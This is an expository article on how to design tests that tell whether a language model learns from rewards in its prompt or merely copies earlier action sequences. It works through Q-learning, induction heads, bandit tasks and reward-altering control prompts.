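# Testing whether a language model learns from reward in its prompt or copies action sequences

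## What the test has to decide

In-context reinforcement learning occurs when a language model chooses better actions by using the rewards recorded in its prompt, with no change to its weights. A language model is a network that takes in a text, called the prompt, and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The weights are the numbers inside the network, which training sets before the prompt is written. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts the weights after successes and failures, but a model whose weights are fixed can learn about those outcomes only from the prompt.

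One way to look for this ability is an action-prediction test, which gives the model another agent's recorded history and scores the probability the model assigns to the agent's next action. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025) ran this test on Meta's Llama 3 70B in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, using the moves of a simple learning agent on a small grid. Llama's predictions improved as the history grew, which could mean that it was learning from reward, but they caution that Llama "could simply learn the action sequence". An agent that has found a good route keeps taking it, so its history becomes repetitive, and a model that only continues repeated sequences will also predict its actions better as the history grows.

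### A prompt with a gap at the end

Picture five places in a row, from left to right: yard, pantry, hall, study, garden. Stepping out into the yard pays 1 point and ends the game. Stepping out into the garden pays 10 and ends it too. Every other move pays nothing. The model gets no such description, only the log of an agent that has played twice and is about to play again:

> Episode 1: You are in the hall. You go right. You get 0 points. You are in the study. You go right. You get 10 points. Episode over.
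>
> Episode 2: You are in the hall. You go left. You get 0 points. You are in the pantry. You go right. You get 0 points. You are in the hall. You go left. You get 0 points. You are in the pantry. You go left. You get 1 point. Episode over.
>
> Episode 3: You are in the hall. You go

The model has to supply the next word. In reinforcement learning terms, the room is the state, going left or right is the action, the points are the reward, and one game from start to exit is an episode. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent's policy may change as it learns, so its later moves can depend on its earlier rewards.

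### What learning from the rewards would involve

Q-learning is a standard algorithm for this kind of problem. It keeps a table with one number for each action in each state, the Q-value: the estimated total future reward of taking that action there, with later rewards discounted. After each move it corrects one entry:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,·) − Q(s,a)]

Here s is the state, a the action, r the reward and s′ the next state. The term max Q(s′,·) is the highest Q-value among the actions available in s′. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less, and the learning rate α scales each correction. The bracketed expression is the temporal-difference (TD) error, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the table's previous value for a in s.

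Every entry starts at 0, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. On the last move of Episode 1, the agent goes right from the study and gets 10 points. The game is then over, so the next state is worth 0. The TD error is 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 10, and the entry for going right from the study rises from 0 to 0.5 × 10 = 5.

Learning which way to go from the hall takes a second pass through the log. When the agent moved from the hall to the study in Episode 1, the study's entries were still 0, so that update changed nothing, and after the first pass the hall's entries for left and right are still equal. On the second pass, the study is already worth 5, so the entry for going right from the hall becomes 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 5) = 2.25.

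| State and action | After one pass | After two passes | After many passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study, right | 5 | 7.5 | 10 |
| Hall, right | 0 | 2.25 | 9 |
| Hall, left | 0 | 0.57 | 7.29 |
| Pantry, right | 0 | 1.01 | 8.1 |
| Pantry, left | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |

Reward generally spreads backwards through the table like this. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives an example with a reward of 1 at the end of a row of three states. The middle state's value rises to 0.9 in the second episode, and the first state's to 0.81 in the third. Q-learning can also learn from old moves, including those of another agent. Demircan and colleagues relied on this when they built a Q-learning model to compare with Llama. In the grid task, they averaged the TD error over the entire history, reasoning that a transformer like Llama can easily draw on many past episodes at once.

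### What copying would involve

A transformer moves information between positions in a text through components called attention heads. At each position, a head assigns weights to the earlier positions and takes in information from those with the most weight. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied heads that complete patterns, called induction heads. If B followed A earlier in the text and A appears again, an induction head finds the earlier A, attends to the B after it, and raises the probability that B comes next.

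This takes two heads in different layers. The head in the earlier layer copies into each position some information about the previous token, so the position that holds B also contains information about A. The induction head, in the later layer, attends to a position where this copied information matches the current token. Without the first step it would have nothing to match, because B and the second A initially have no information in common, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains.

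In the house log, the words before the gap are "You are in the hall. You go". They occur three times earlier, followed once by "right" and twice by "left", including the most recent time, so copying favours "left". The match has to include the room, because "go" alone precedes "right" three times and "left" three times. Olsson and colleagues' definition covers matches on several recent tokens, and they suggest that large models also match text that is similar but not identical. The points don't affect what copying favours, because changing the 10 in Episode 1 to 1,000 or −10 would not change the three matches or the words that follow them.

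It is less clear how much of this applies to a model the size of Llama 3 70B. Olsson and colleagues had causal evidence for small models but mostly correlational evidence for large ones. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, disabled heads in twelve models of up to 7 billion parameters and measured how well the models still picked up a task from ten examples. Performance depended mainly on function-vector heads, whose output encodes which task the examples illustrate. In models above a billion parameters, disabling induction heads while sparing the function-vector heads hurt performance about as little as disabling heads at random. The copying hypothesis should therefore not be tied to one circuit. Action copying is the behaviour of predicting an action because it followed similar text earlier in the prompt, whatever reward it earned. Induction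 heads show that transformers can learn a simple mechanism for it.

### Three explanations and where they part

Besides copying actions or learning values, a model could find the episode with the highest total reward and repeat, in each room, whatever the agent did there. This strategy, called retrieval here, uses the rewards only to rank whole episodes and estimates no values. The look-up model of Demircan and colleagues is a rule of this kind. Value learning, as in Q-learning, combines rewards across episodes to estimate the value of each action in each state.

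In the hall, retrieval and value learning both predict right. Retrieval does so because the agent went right in episode 1, which scored best, and value learning does so based on the table above. If the two rewards are swapped, so that the garden gives 1 and the yard gives 10, both methods predict left. Copying predicts left before and after the swap. The evidence against copying is therefore a change in the model's prediction when only the rewards have changed, since a single answer of "left" or "right" could have many causes.

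Starting Episode 3 in the pantry, with the original rewards, distinguishes retrieval from value learning. Episode 1 never passed through the pantry, so retrieval has nothing to repeat. Value learning can still choose an action, because going right from the pantry led to the hall in Episode 2, and the hall led to 10 points in Episode 1. The update combines these facts and gives right a value of 8.1 and left a value of 1, even though no episode in the log contains the whole route.

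| Explanation | Start in the hall | Hall, payments exchanged | Start in the pantry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action copying | Left | Left | Even, or left if recent text counts for more |
| Retrieval from the best episode | Right | Left | No preference |
| Value learning | Right | Left | Right |

The table can't show whether a model that gives the value-learning answers holds anything like a Q-value. The model might instead work out the map of the house and search it for a path to the garden. That would also be learning from reward, though by a different algorithm.

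Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, compare the two simplest predictions. If the model learns from reward, it should reproduce high-scoring attempts more often and low-scoring ones less. If it imitates, seeing an attempt should make it more likely to reproduce that attempt, whatever the score. A real model may well do some of each. They gave Qwen-3.5-9B, a fairly small open model, programming problems with ten earlier attempts at each. Including the worst attempt raised its log probability by 0.416 per token when the prompt contained no scores. The rise was 0.360 with true scores and 0.474 when the worst attempt was falsely given a top score.

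So the scores had an effect in the direction that reinforcement learning predicts, but exposure had a larger one. Kwon and colleagues put the reward's influence at about 14 per cent of the effect of exposure, using the prompt without scores as the baseline. The gap between a true and a false score is about twice as large, at 0.114, or 27 per cent of the effect of exposure. It's hard to know how far this generalises. Each programming attempt counts as a single action, so an earlier state can't gain value from a later one, and Kwon and colleagues tested no model above 100 billion parameters.

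### Memorised from the prompt or from pretraining

A model can repeat a sequence of actions because the sequence stands earlier in the prompt, or because something like it stood in the text on which the model trained. Copying from the prompt is the concern here. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term in-weights learning for answers that come from training, and in-context learning for answers that come from examples in the prompt. It keeps in-context reinforcement learning for a model that improves on a growing record of its own states, actions and rewards. (An action-prediction test is a step removed from that, since the record belongs to another agent.)

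Recall from training is the easier of the two to exclude. Pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text, almost certainly included tutorials with grid worlds and their solutions, which a model might recall. To prevent this, the experimenter can replace "left" and "right" with invented words such as "dax" and "wug", draw new words for every run, and randomize the layout and rewards. No training text can then contain the fact that "dax" leads to 10 points in a particular run, because the experimenter created that fact for the run. Demircan and colleagues took a similar precaution in a separate task, where Llama had to predict a random walk through a network of fifteen nodes and each run used newly drawn node names. Their grid task kept the ordinary words for directions.

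Invented action names don't stop a model from copying action sequences in its prompt. Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, so these heads can copy "dax" as well as "left". If a model copes with invented names, that shows the answers aren't stored in its weights, but not whether it learns from the rewards.

A model can also rely on pretraining in a subtler way that renaming doesn't prevent. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothesis that early systems trained specifically to adapt to new tasks identify which training task the new one resembles and act as if it were that task. A maze with strange names still resembles a maze, so varying the structure of the task, especially by putting the reward where a familiar maze wouldn't have it, helps more than varying the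 vocabulary.

### Why it matters which explanation is right

In their survey, Moeini and colleagues report the hypothesis that in-context reinforcement learning happens because the network runs a reinforcement-learning algorithm in its forward pass, the single sweep of computation from input to output. Demircan and colleagues claim evidence for one such algorithm, TD learning, in models trained only to predict text. If copying explains why the models' predictions improve, the improvement doesn't support that claim. The survey counts imitation learning as reinforcement learning, so a model that imitated a good agent and ignored the rewards could qualify as a reinforcement learner by that definition, but not by the narrower one, which requires improvement from rewards.

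A model that clearly responds to reward may still not be running the algorithm its behaviour suggests. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, trained transformers on bandit problems, which are repeated choices among options with unknown average payoffs. In theory, under idealised conditions, such a network performs Bayesian posterior sampling, which means it draws a guess about the payoffs from its current beliefs and acts on that guess. In these bandits, the order of past choices and their rewards carries no information, so changing it should not change a posterior sampler's action probabilities. The trained networks failed tests of this, even where they earned nearly as much as a true posterior sampler.

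The answer also matters in practice. Olsson and colleagues point out that learning inside the prompt makes a model's behaviour after a long context harder to predict. The behaviour of a model that pursues reward in its context will change differently from that of a model that repeats what the context contains. People who build agents often keep failed attempts in the prompt as warnings. In the programming experiment of Kwon and colleagues, the model reproduced the worst attempt in 0.7 per cent of its answers when the prompt contained no earlier attempts, and in 2.5 per cent when it contained that attempt with its low score.

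## Choosing a task in which the rewards matter

Exchanging the two payments in the house log reversed the prediction of a model that learns from reward. Many tasks don't allow this test, because a model can infer the rewards, or the information they would have given, from the places the agent visited and the moves it made. In such a task, even a model that is very good at learning from reward could predict equally well with the rewards removed.

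### What the rewards have to add

A reward control needs a task in which the rewards help predict the agent's next action, even for someone who already knows every past action and every state up to the present one. Conditional mutual information measures how much, on average, the rewards reduce that person's uncertainty about the next action.

I(next action; rewards | states, past actions) = H(next action | states, past actions) − H(next action | states, past actions, rewards)

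H is the entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an event with only one possible outcome has an entropy of 0. The average covers all the logs that the task and the agent could produce, so it depends on what the experimenter redraws for each run.

Applying this measure to reward controls is an inference from its definition, not a published result. The same is true of the calculations in the corridor and slot machine examples below.

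When the quantity is zero, a reward control is hard to interpret whatever the result. If altering the rewards makes no difference, the model may be copying, or it may not have needed the rewards. If altering them does make a difference, the model may have learned from the true rewards, or the false ones may simply have disrupted its predictions. Language models use their prompts imperfectly, and a log that records a point for walking into a wall could disrupt predictions for many reasons.

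### A corridor where the rewards are redundant

An example task has five cells in a row, numbered 1 to 5. The agent starts in cell 1. Each step gives a reward of −1, except that entering cell 5 gives +1 and ends the episode. An early episode might visit cells 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, with a reward of −1 for each of the first five steps and +1 for the last.

If the rewards were blacked out, anyone who knows the rule could fill them back in, with +1 for arriving in cell 5 and −1 for arriving anywhere else. They could also work out the episode's total, which is always 2 minus the number of steps. Because the reward is a function of the state reached, it adds no information for a reader who knows the states. The conditional mutual information is therefore exactly zero, even if the agent is a Q-learner that depends entirely on reward.

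Even without being told the rule, a reader can infer that the agent is probably trying to reach cell 5 quickly, because every episode ends there and the episodes get shorter. This guess also works from a starting cell that the log has never used, so a model could predict the right move there without copying a route or using any of the rewards. The 5×5 grid world of Demircan and colleagues uses the same reward rule.

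One fix is to start the agent in the middle, put an exit at each end, and toss a coin before each run to decide which exit gives 1 point and which takes away 10. Each exit's reward is still fixed within a run, but a reader can no longer identify the good exit from where early episodes end. The reader has to see the rewards, at least until the agent starts using the good exit every time.

### Two slot machines

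A two-armed bandit has two options with random payoffs. *Meta-in-context learning in large language models* (2023) presents them to the model as slot machines in a casino. Because the payoffs are random, the same choice can earn different rewards. In a sample prompt from *EVOLVE* (Nie, Su and colleagues, 2024), for example, a shop assistant recommends the same overcoat twice, earning a reward of 1 the first time and 0 the second.

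An agent chooses between a copper machine and a silver machine. One gives 1 point 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent of the time, and a coin toss decides which is which in each run. The agent tries copper, silver, copper, silver. It then always chooses the machine with the higher average reward so far, tossing a coin if the averages are equal. Its fifth choice is copper after rewards of 1, 0, 1, 0 and silver after rewards of 0, 1, 0, 1. The states and past actions are identical in these two runs, so only the rewards can distinguish them.

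Without the rewards, both options are equally likely for the fifth choice, so its entropy is 1 bit. With the rewards, a reader can tell which machine the agent will choose unless the averages are equal, which happens in about 15 per cent of runs. The rewards therefore provide 0.85 bits of information about the fifth choice. They provide only 0.37 bits about the sixth, because the fifth choice is already evidence of which machine has given higher average rewards. An agent that has just chosen copper chooses it again 92 per cent of the time, so a reader can predict with that accuracy by copying the previous choice.

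So the value of the rewards depends on the step as well as the task. In this bandit, it falls by more than half in a single step.

### Certain rewards or chance rewards

Random payouts help keep rewards informative. If one machine always pays and the other never does, an agent that stays after a win and switches after a loss soon settles permanently on the paying machine, and its past choices are enough to predict the next one. If the machines pay 80 and 20 per cent of the time, the last reward adds 0.72 bits of information about each choice, however long the log, even for a reader who knows both probabilities. If both pay 50 per cent of the time, it adds a full bit.

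When rewards are random, a learning agent needs longer to find the better option, and an unlucky run can make the worse one look better. Nie and colleagues varied the difficulty of some of their bandits by changing the gap between the options' reward probabilities. In the easy version the best option gives a reward 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent, and in the hard version the figures are 60 and 40. The experiment in *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) used payoffs with reduced variance, so that a model could identify the better option after a few samples. A useful compromise is to make the frequency of each outcome match its probability exactly, as Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024) did for the win-or-lose tasks in *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, so that the better option can't end up with the worse record through bad luck.

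Deterministic rewards are easier to interpret, and they still work if the experimenter randomly chooses a new reward rule for each run. It also helps if good and bad routes look alike apart from their rewards. In Demircan and colleagues' Two-Step Task, for example, Llama picked left or right twice and then received the fixed number of points for that route. All four routes took two moves, so the length of an episode didn't reveal which route earned the most points.

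### Starting states and instructions

If every episode starts in the same state, the best route is always the same sequence of actions. This makes the log easy to analyse, but also makes copying very effective. Random starting states change the best sequence from episode to episode. Demircan and colleagues used them in a larger, 7×7 grid to distinguish Llama's predictions from those of their look-up model.

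Random starts don't make the rewards more informative, though. If every episode ends at the one goal, the rewards in a 7×7 grid are as redundant as those in the corridor. A good task has to make copying fail and make the rewards necessary, and a change that achieves one may not achieve the other.

The instructions can make the rewards unnecessary. In the grid-world task, Llama's prompt included the aim of reaching the goal in as few steps as possible, but not the goal's location. A model could work out the location from where episodes end, and then follow the instruction without using the rewards. Moeini and colleagues distinguish in-context reinforcement learning from goal-conditioned methods because an in-context reinforcement learning agent has to infer its task from the history.

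If the prompt doesn't state the aim at all, though, a model might ignore the points simply because nothing marks them as desirable. *Reflection-Bench* (2024), a set of cognitive tests for language models, uses a compromise in its reversal bandit, where the better option changes during the task. The prompt tells the model to maximise its total reward but doesn't mention the change. The equivalent in an action-prediction test would be to state that the agent's goal is to earn points and leave the model to work out from the log how it earns them.

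A model may also favor a particular letter or the first item in a list, which could be mistaken for learning. To prevent this, Hayes and colleagues gave the machines new random letters in each run and shuffled their order in the prompt.

### Which agent should produce the history

An agent that is still learning is the natural choice, because its next action often depends on a recent reward. Once its behavior settles, that dependence ends. In the small grid used by Demircan and colleagues, the action sequences became "more deterministic over time", so the look-up model fitted well.

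Rising predictability doesn't prove that the agent learned anything. Moeini and colleagues describe training histories that researchers make by taking an expert's moves and adding noise that gradually shrinks. The expert knew the answer from the start, and its moves become easier to predict only because fewer of them are random. A Q-learner that explores on a schedule also becomes easier to predict as its random moves decrease. In the grid world, the share of random moves fell steadily over the first 15 episodes and then stayed at zero, so a model's accuracy could rise in that period even if the model had learned nothing new. Accuracy should therefore be compared with another measurement at the same point in the log, as well as with accuracy at an earlier point.

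A random policy gives the experimenter more control than a learning agent, which chooses better-rewarded options more often. With random choices, the experimenter can make a poor option frequent and a good one rare. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, did this with a bandit of ten coloured buttons. They took histories of 2 to 10 random choices, repeated the last choice up to 100 times, and measured the probability that Google's Gemma 2 models assigned to each button. They classed an answer as greedy if it was the best-rewarded button so far and as frequent if it was the most common one. A button that was both counted as greedy, so an answer was classed as frequent only when another button had a better reward.

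The 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 gave the frequent answer 96 per cent of the time, and the 27-billion-parameter version only 14 per cent. The smaller model was mostly copying, even though the prompt contained an alternative with a higher reward. However, the repeats came in an unbroken run, and the repeated button was also the most recent one, so the test doesn't show whether the smaller model followed frequency or recency. Scattering the repeats through the history would separate the two.

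A purely random agent has another drawback for an action-prediction test. Nothing in the log helps predict its next action, so the conditional mutual information is again zero. The experimenter can instead score the model's preference for the option with the highest reward, as Schmied and colleagues did. Or the agent can explore at random and then make one choice based on its rewards, much like the fifth choice in the slot machine example.

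Offering familiar options in new pairs also helps separate the effects of frequency and reward. In *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models*, Hayes and colleagues trained models on fixed pairs of machines, showing the payoffs of both machines after each choice, and then offered every possible pairing without further feedback. Most of these pairings were new, so the model had no earlier choice between the same two machines to copy, but it could still favour a machine that it had often chosen in its old pair. The most useful new pairs are therefore those in which the machine chosen less often pays more. In one such case, an option with an average payoff of 21 was the worse of its original pair, and an option with an average of 18 was the better of its own. An agent that had learned to choose well within each original pair would have picked the 18-point option more often, even though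 the 21-point option pays more.

### Reversals and the choices worth scoring

A reversal swaps the payoffs partway through, so the option that used to be better becomes worse. The two explanations disagree most just after the reversal, before the agent has adjusted. Suppose the copper machine has been the better one and the agent has chosen it thirty times in a row. A model that copies action sequences will predict copper with great confidence. But once copper begins to lose, a model that learns from the rewards can predict a switch to silver before the agent's actions show any sign of it.

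The useful period can begin only after the agent has received a reward under the new payoffs, which excludes the first choice after the reversal. Its length depends on the agent's learning rate. Suppose the agent's estimates are 0.8 for copper and 0.2 for silver, and it always chooses the option with the higher estimate. The estimate for copper falls below the one for silver after three losses in a row if the learning rate is 0.5, and after fourteen if it is 0.1. The period ends a few choices after the agent switches, when the log contains enough silver choices for copying to predict silver too.

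How often to reverse the rewards is a matter of judgement. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) describes a task with a single reversal after trial 50, chosen to isolate how behaviour adapts. The task in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) changes the best of three options every 15 trials, for five changes in 90 trials. Frequent reversals supply more informative choices, but if they come at regular intervals, a model could learn the interval from the agent's earlier switches and predict the next one by counting, which random intervals prevent.

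Averaging accuracy over a long log hides most of the difference between a model that copies and one that also uses the rewards. In a log of 200 choices, for example, 180 might come from settled periods and 20 from early learning or the aftermath of a reversal. If a copying model predicts 95 per cent of the settled choices and half of the others, its overall accuracy is 90.5 per cent. If a model that also uses the rewards does equally well on the settled choices and predicts 80 per cent of the others, its overall accuracy is 93.5 per cent. The models differ by 30 points on the 20 unsettled choices but by only 3 points overall, so both look highly accurate.

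The experimenter should therefore score the informative choices separately, and pick them without looking at the model's answers. One way to pick them is to run two simple predictors on the agent's log, one that counts past choices and one that keeps a running average of rewards, and select the points where they disagree. The experimenter should not select only the points where the agent switched, because copying would then be certain to fail, and a model that predicted switches at random would look as if it had learned.

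### Checks before running a model

An experimenter can judge a task from simulated logs alone, with these questions:

1. With the rewards blacked out, could a reader still recover them, or find the goal from where episodes end and how long they last?
2. Does something about the payoffs change from run to run, so that a reader can't know them in advance?
3. Can the same states and past actions come with different rewards and lead to different next actions?
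4. Over many simulated runs, does a predictor that sees the rewards beat one that sees only states and actions, and at which choices?
5. At those choices, do the most frequent and the most recent action both differ from the one the rewards favour?
6. Could a model get the answer from the instructions, the option names or the timing of a reversal?
7. Does each run contain enough informative choices to measure a difference without the settled ones?

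## Building control prompts with identical actions

When the rewards in a task carry information, an experimenter can test whether a model uses it by giving the model two prompts with the same states and actions but different rewards. The second prompt is an identical-action control. As with the exchanged payments in the house log, only a model that uses the rewards should change its predictions.

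### Writing one history twice

The experimenter lets an agent play the task and saves every state, action and reward as data. A template then turns the data into text, such as "You are in the hall. You go left. You get 0 points." To make the control, the experimenter changes the rewards in the data and runs the template again, which is safer than editing the text by hand. The experimenter can check the result by deleting everything that depends on reward from both prompts, which should leave two identical texts.

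The experimenter then runs the action-prediction test on both prompts. After each prediction, the next line of the log contains the agent's recorded action, even if the model predicted a different one, so the action histories in the two prompts stay identical. This matters because bad rewards can also do harm by leading to poor actions. *PARL* (2025) used a language model as the agent in three reinforcement learning tasks, and the agent failed to learn when its prompt contained random rewards. But the agent chose its own actions, so the prompt could also have contained more poor actions.

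A language model computes a prediction after each token, so one pass through the log is enough to score every action in it. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) used this to measure predictions at every context length without extra computation. In the grid world, Demircan and colleagues read Llama's probabilities at the word "go", just before each direction, over the first 320 steps of 50 runs. If an action takes several tokens, the experimenter adds up their log probabilities. Dividing each action's probability by the total for all legal actions also helps, because otherwise a prompt that raises the probability of an irrelevant word could look like one that raises the probability of the wrong move.

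When a control prompt changes the rewards, any other text that depends on them must change too. The grid-world prompts ended an episode with a line such as "You finished with -3 points." If the control kept the old total, the total would contradict the new rewards and reveal the original result. Running scores, messages such as "You win" and any comments the agent wrote about its results would cause the same problem. In the house log, the yard earns the agent "1 point" and the garden "10 points", so swapping only the numbers would produce "10 point", a grammatical error that could reveal the swap.

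### Four choices with two sets of rewards

Suppose an agent chooses between A and B four times and picks A, A, B, B. The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0 in the true log and 0, 0, 1, 1 in the control. Both prompts contain two 1s and two 0s.

A value learner starts with a value of 0.5 for each option. With a learning rate of 0.5, it moves the chosen option's value halfway towards each reward. In the true log, A rises to 0.75 and then 0.875, while B falls to 0.25 and then 0.125. A softmax rule turns these values into choice probabilities:

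P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[Q(A) − Q(B)]))

The inverse temperature β sets how strongly the learner favours the option with the higher value. With β = 3, the difference of 0.75 gives A a probability of 0.905. In the control, the two values are swapped, so A's probability is 0.095.

A model that copies the most frequent action gives A a probability of 0.5 in both prompts, because each action occurs twice. A model that copies the latest action favours B in both. Changing the rewards therefore doesn't affect either model's predictions.

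The reward effect measures the response:

reward effect = log P(next action | true rewards) − log P(next action | control rewards)

If the agent's next choice is A, the value learner's reward effect is log 0.905 − log 0.095 = 2.25 nats (natural-logarithm units), which means that the true rewards make A about 9.5 times as probable. Both copying models have a reward effect of zero.

A single choice can be misleading, however. If the agent happens to pick B next, the same value learner's reward effect is −2.25 nats. An agent that follows the value learner's rule picks A 90.5 per cent of the time, so the reward effect averages 1.82 nats over many such logs.

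If a learning agent made the four choices, it made them in response to the true rewards, so in the control it may appear to abandon an option that pays and stick with one that doesn't. A model could predict such a log badly because the behaviour makes no sense, even if it hadn't learned which option was better. Having the experimenter fix the four choices in advance, as in the slot machine example, avoids this because both sets of rewards are then equally plausible.

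### Ways to alter the rewards

An episode of ten steps with nine rewards of −1 and one of +1 has a total reward of −8. If the experimenter redraws each reward as −1 or +1 at even odds, regardless of what the agent did, the episode contains five +1s on average, and its average total rises to 0. Only about 1 per cent of redrawn episodes have exactly one +1. The control then differs from the original in how much reward the task seems to give, as well as in which actions are rewarded.

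Drawing rewards from the original mix, as Kwon and colleagues did with their programming scores, reduces this difference. In the ten-step episode, each step would have a one in ten chance of +1. The average reward would match the original, but about 35 per cent of episodes would contain no +1.

Shuffling the rewards changes their order but not their values. Shuffling within an episode also preserves its total reward. A model that retrieves episodes by total reward would therefore pick the same episode as before, while a model that learns action values would credit the wrong moves. Shuffling across the whole log also changes the episode totals, so it misleads both kinds of model.

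Removing the rewards shows whether the reward text helps at all, but it also shortens the prompt and brings the actions closer together. Position can matter a great deal. When Kwon and colleagues moved the best earlier attempt to the end of the prompt without changing its score, the share of answers that reproduced it rose from 3.0 to 13.2 per cent. A control should therefore keep the episodes in the same order, and a placeholder such as "You get [hidden] points" keeps the spacing roughly the same.

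Using the same reward throughout also keeps the text in place, but it can still affect which action a learner prefers. Suppose the agent has chosen A three times and B once, and every reward is 1. The value learner from the previous example now gives A a probability of 0.64, because it has raised A's value more often than B's. If every reward is 0, it gives A 0.36. A model that learns from reward could therefore appear to copy the most frequent action or avoid it, depending on the constant. Kwon and colleagues tried a constant of 0, which marked every earlier attempt as a failure. The share of answers matching any of those attempts fell only from 30.5 to about 27 per cent, still far above the 16.3 per cent without earlier attempts in the prompt.

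Swapping the signs of the rewards gives the ten-step episode nine +1s and one −1, so its total changes from −8 to +8. For scores between 0 and 1, where changing the sign would produce values outside the range, Kwon and colleagues subtracted each score from the sum of the highest and lowest possible scores, so 0.2 becomes 0.8. They also changed the score of only one attempt, which leaves nearly all of the prompt the same and shows how the model treats that attempt.

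The last option is a reward that is wrong but consistent. The experimenter draws a false reward for each combination of state and action, and uses it every time that combination occurs. Going left from the hall might always pay 3 points, for example. The log still contains a reward rule that a model could learn, but it favours different actions. Passages that repeated word for word still do so, whereas randomising or shuffling the rewards breaks them up, which can make copying harder. (In a task with random payoffs, the original log has little exact repetition to lose.)

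| Alteration | Reward frequencies | Total reward | Prompt length | Exact repetition | Link between action and reward | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised | Kept on average if drawn from the original mix | Same as frequencies | Kept | Broken up | Broken on average | Learning from reward against copying |
| Shuffled within episodes | Kept | Kept in every episode | Kept | Broken up | Weakened | Credit for single moves against ranking of episodes |
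| Shuffled across episodes | Kept | Kept for the log only | Kept | Broken up | Broken on average | Use of rewards beyond their overall mix |
| Yoked (from another run) | Similar | Similar | Kept if episodes match | Broken up | Weakened | Whether a realistic rise in reward is enough |
| Removed | Lost | Lost | Shorter | Kept | Absent | Whether reward text helps at all |
| Constant | Lost | Usually changed | Kept | Kept or increased | Absent | Whether the help comes from the reward values |
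| Sign-swapped | Exchanged | Sign reversed | Kept | Kept | Reversed | Whether predictions follow the direction of reward |
| Wrong but consistent | Usually changed | Usually changed | Kept | Kept | Replaced by a false one | Learning a reward rule against copying repeated text |

The entries for prompt length assume that the old and new rewards take up the same number of tokens. This is easier to arrange with "+1" and "-1" than with "10" and "1".

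### Rewards from another agent's run

Yoked rewards come from a second agent that played the same task. The name comes from animal learning, where experimenters tie one animal's outcomes to another's behaviour. *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) describes the experiment that Seligman and Maier published in 1967. One animal could end each electric shock by pressing a panel. Its yoked partner received the same shocks, which stopped when the first animal pressed, whatever the partner did. The animals with control later learned to escape shocks in a new box, as did animals that had received no shocks, but the yoked animals failed to learn to escape.

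Yoking separates the effect of receiving an outcome from the effect of causing it, and it works with rewards as well. In *The role of the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis*, a study of mice, each yoked animal received a food pellet whenever its partner did, whether or not it pressed its own lever.

Baratta and colleagues define a contingency between an act and an outcome as a difference between the outcome's probability given the act and its probability without the act. An experimenter can check every control prompt by subtracting the second probability from the first. In the A, A, B, B example, the true rewards are 1 after every A and 0 after every B, so the difference is 1. With rewards of 1, 0, 1, 0, the difference is 0, and with 0, 0, 1, 1, it is −1. The last control therefore reverses the link between action and reward instead of removing it.

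This check is especially useful for yoked prompts, because two agents that learn the same task tend to earn more as they go on. Suppose the first agent settles on silver and the second settles on copper. The second agent's later rewards are mostly wins, and the yoked prompt pairs those wins with the first agent's later choices, which are silver. Silver still looks like the better option, even though the rewards came from copper. A small reward effect against such a control would be hard to interpret. Taking the rewards from an agent that chose at random avoids this problem, but it also removes the realistic rise in rewards that yoking was meant to keep.

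*A Critical Review of the Support for Variability as an Operant Dimension* identifies another limit of yoking, which matches how often rewards come and how long they take but doesn't reproduce the consistent failure of one particular response. That failure can itself make an animal's behaviour more varied. The equivalent in a log would be the run of losses after a reversal, which yoked rewards would scatter across both options.

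Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, explains Russell Church's 1964 objection to experiments in which two animals get the same shocks but only one can end them. The animals are different individuals, and the shocks end when the animal with control presses, so their timing suits that animal better than its partner. Testing more pairs doesn't remove this bias, but it is less of a problem for language models. Schulz avoided it by using two copies of one small language model, and an action-prediction test also avoids it, because the same model reads both prompts.

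Schulz's second experiment resembles the identical-action control, although it changed the model's weights through training. It compared 16 pairs of model copies. In each update, both copies in a pair trained on the same eight prewritten answer sequences, two of which were "B, then A", and each copy received two rewards. One copy always received its rewards for the "B, then A" sequences. The other received them for two sequences chosen without regard to the answers, and Schulz checked beforehand that these rewards and the answers were independent. In all 16 pairs, the copy whose rewards depended on the answers later learned a new task faster.

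### What random and flipped labels showed

Experimenters had already used a similar control for few-shot prompts, which give a model solved examples before a new question. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, took 16 examples, such as sentences labeled "positive" or "negative", and replaced the labels with random ones. Across 12 models, performance mostly fell by no more than 5 percentage points. The average drop was 2.6 points for classification and 1.7 for multiple choice, and smaller still when they drew the random labels according to the true label frequencies. They concluded that the examples helped mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of text and the format.

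Flipping the labels is a harder test. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reversed the example labels in tasks with two answers but scored the models on the true labels. A model that learned the reversed rule would score below 50 per cent, and one that ignored the examples' labels would keep its accuracy. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3 per cent to 22.5 per cent, while small models hardly changed. Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31 per cent, but the versions trained to follow instructions did not fall below chance.

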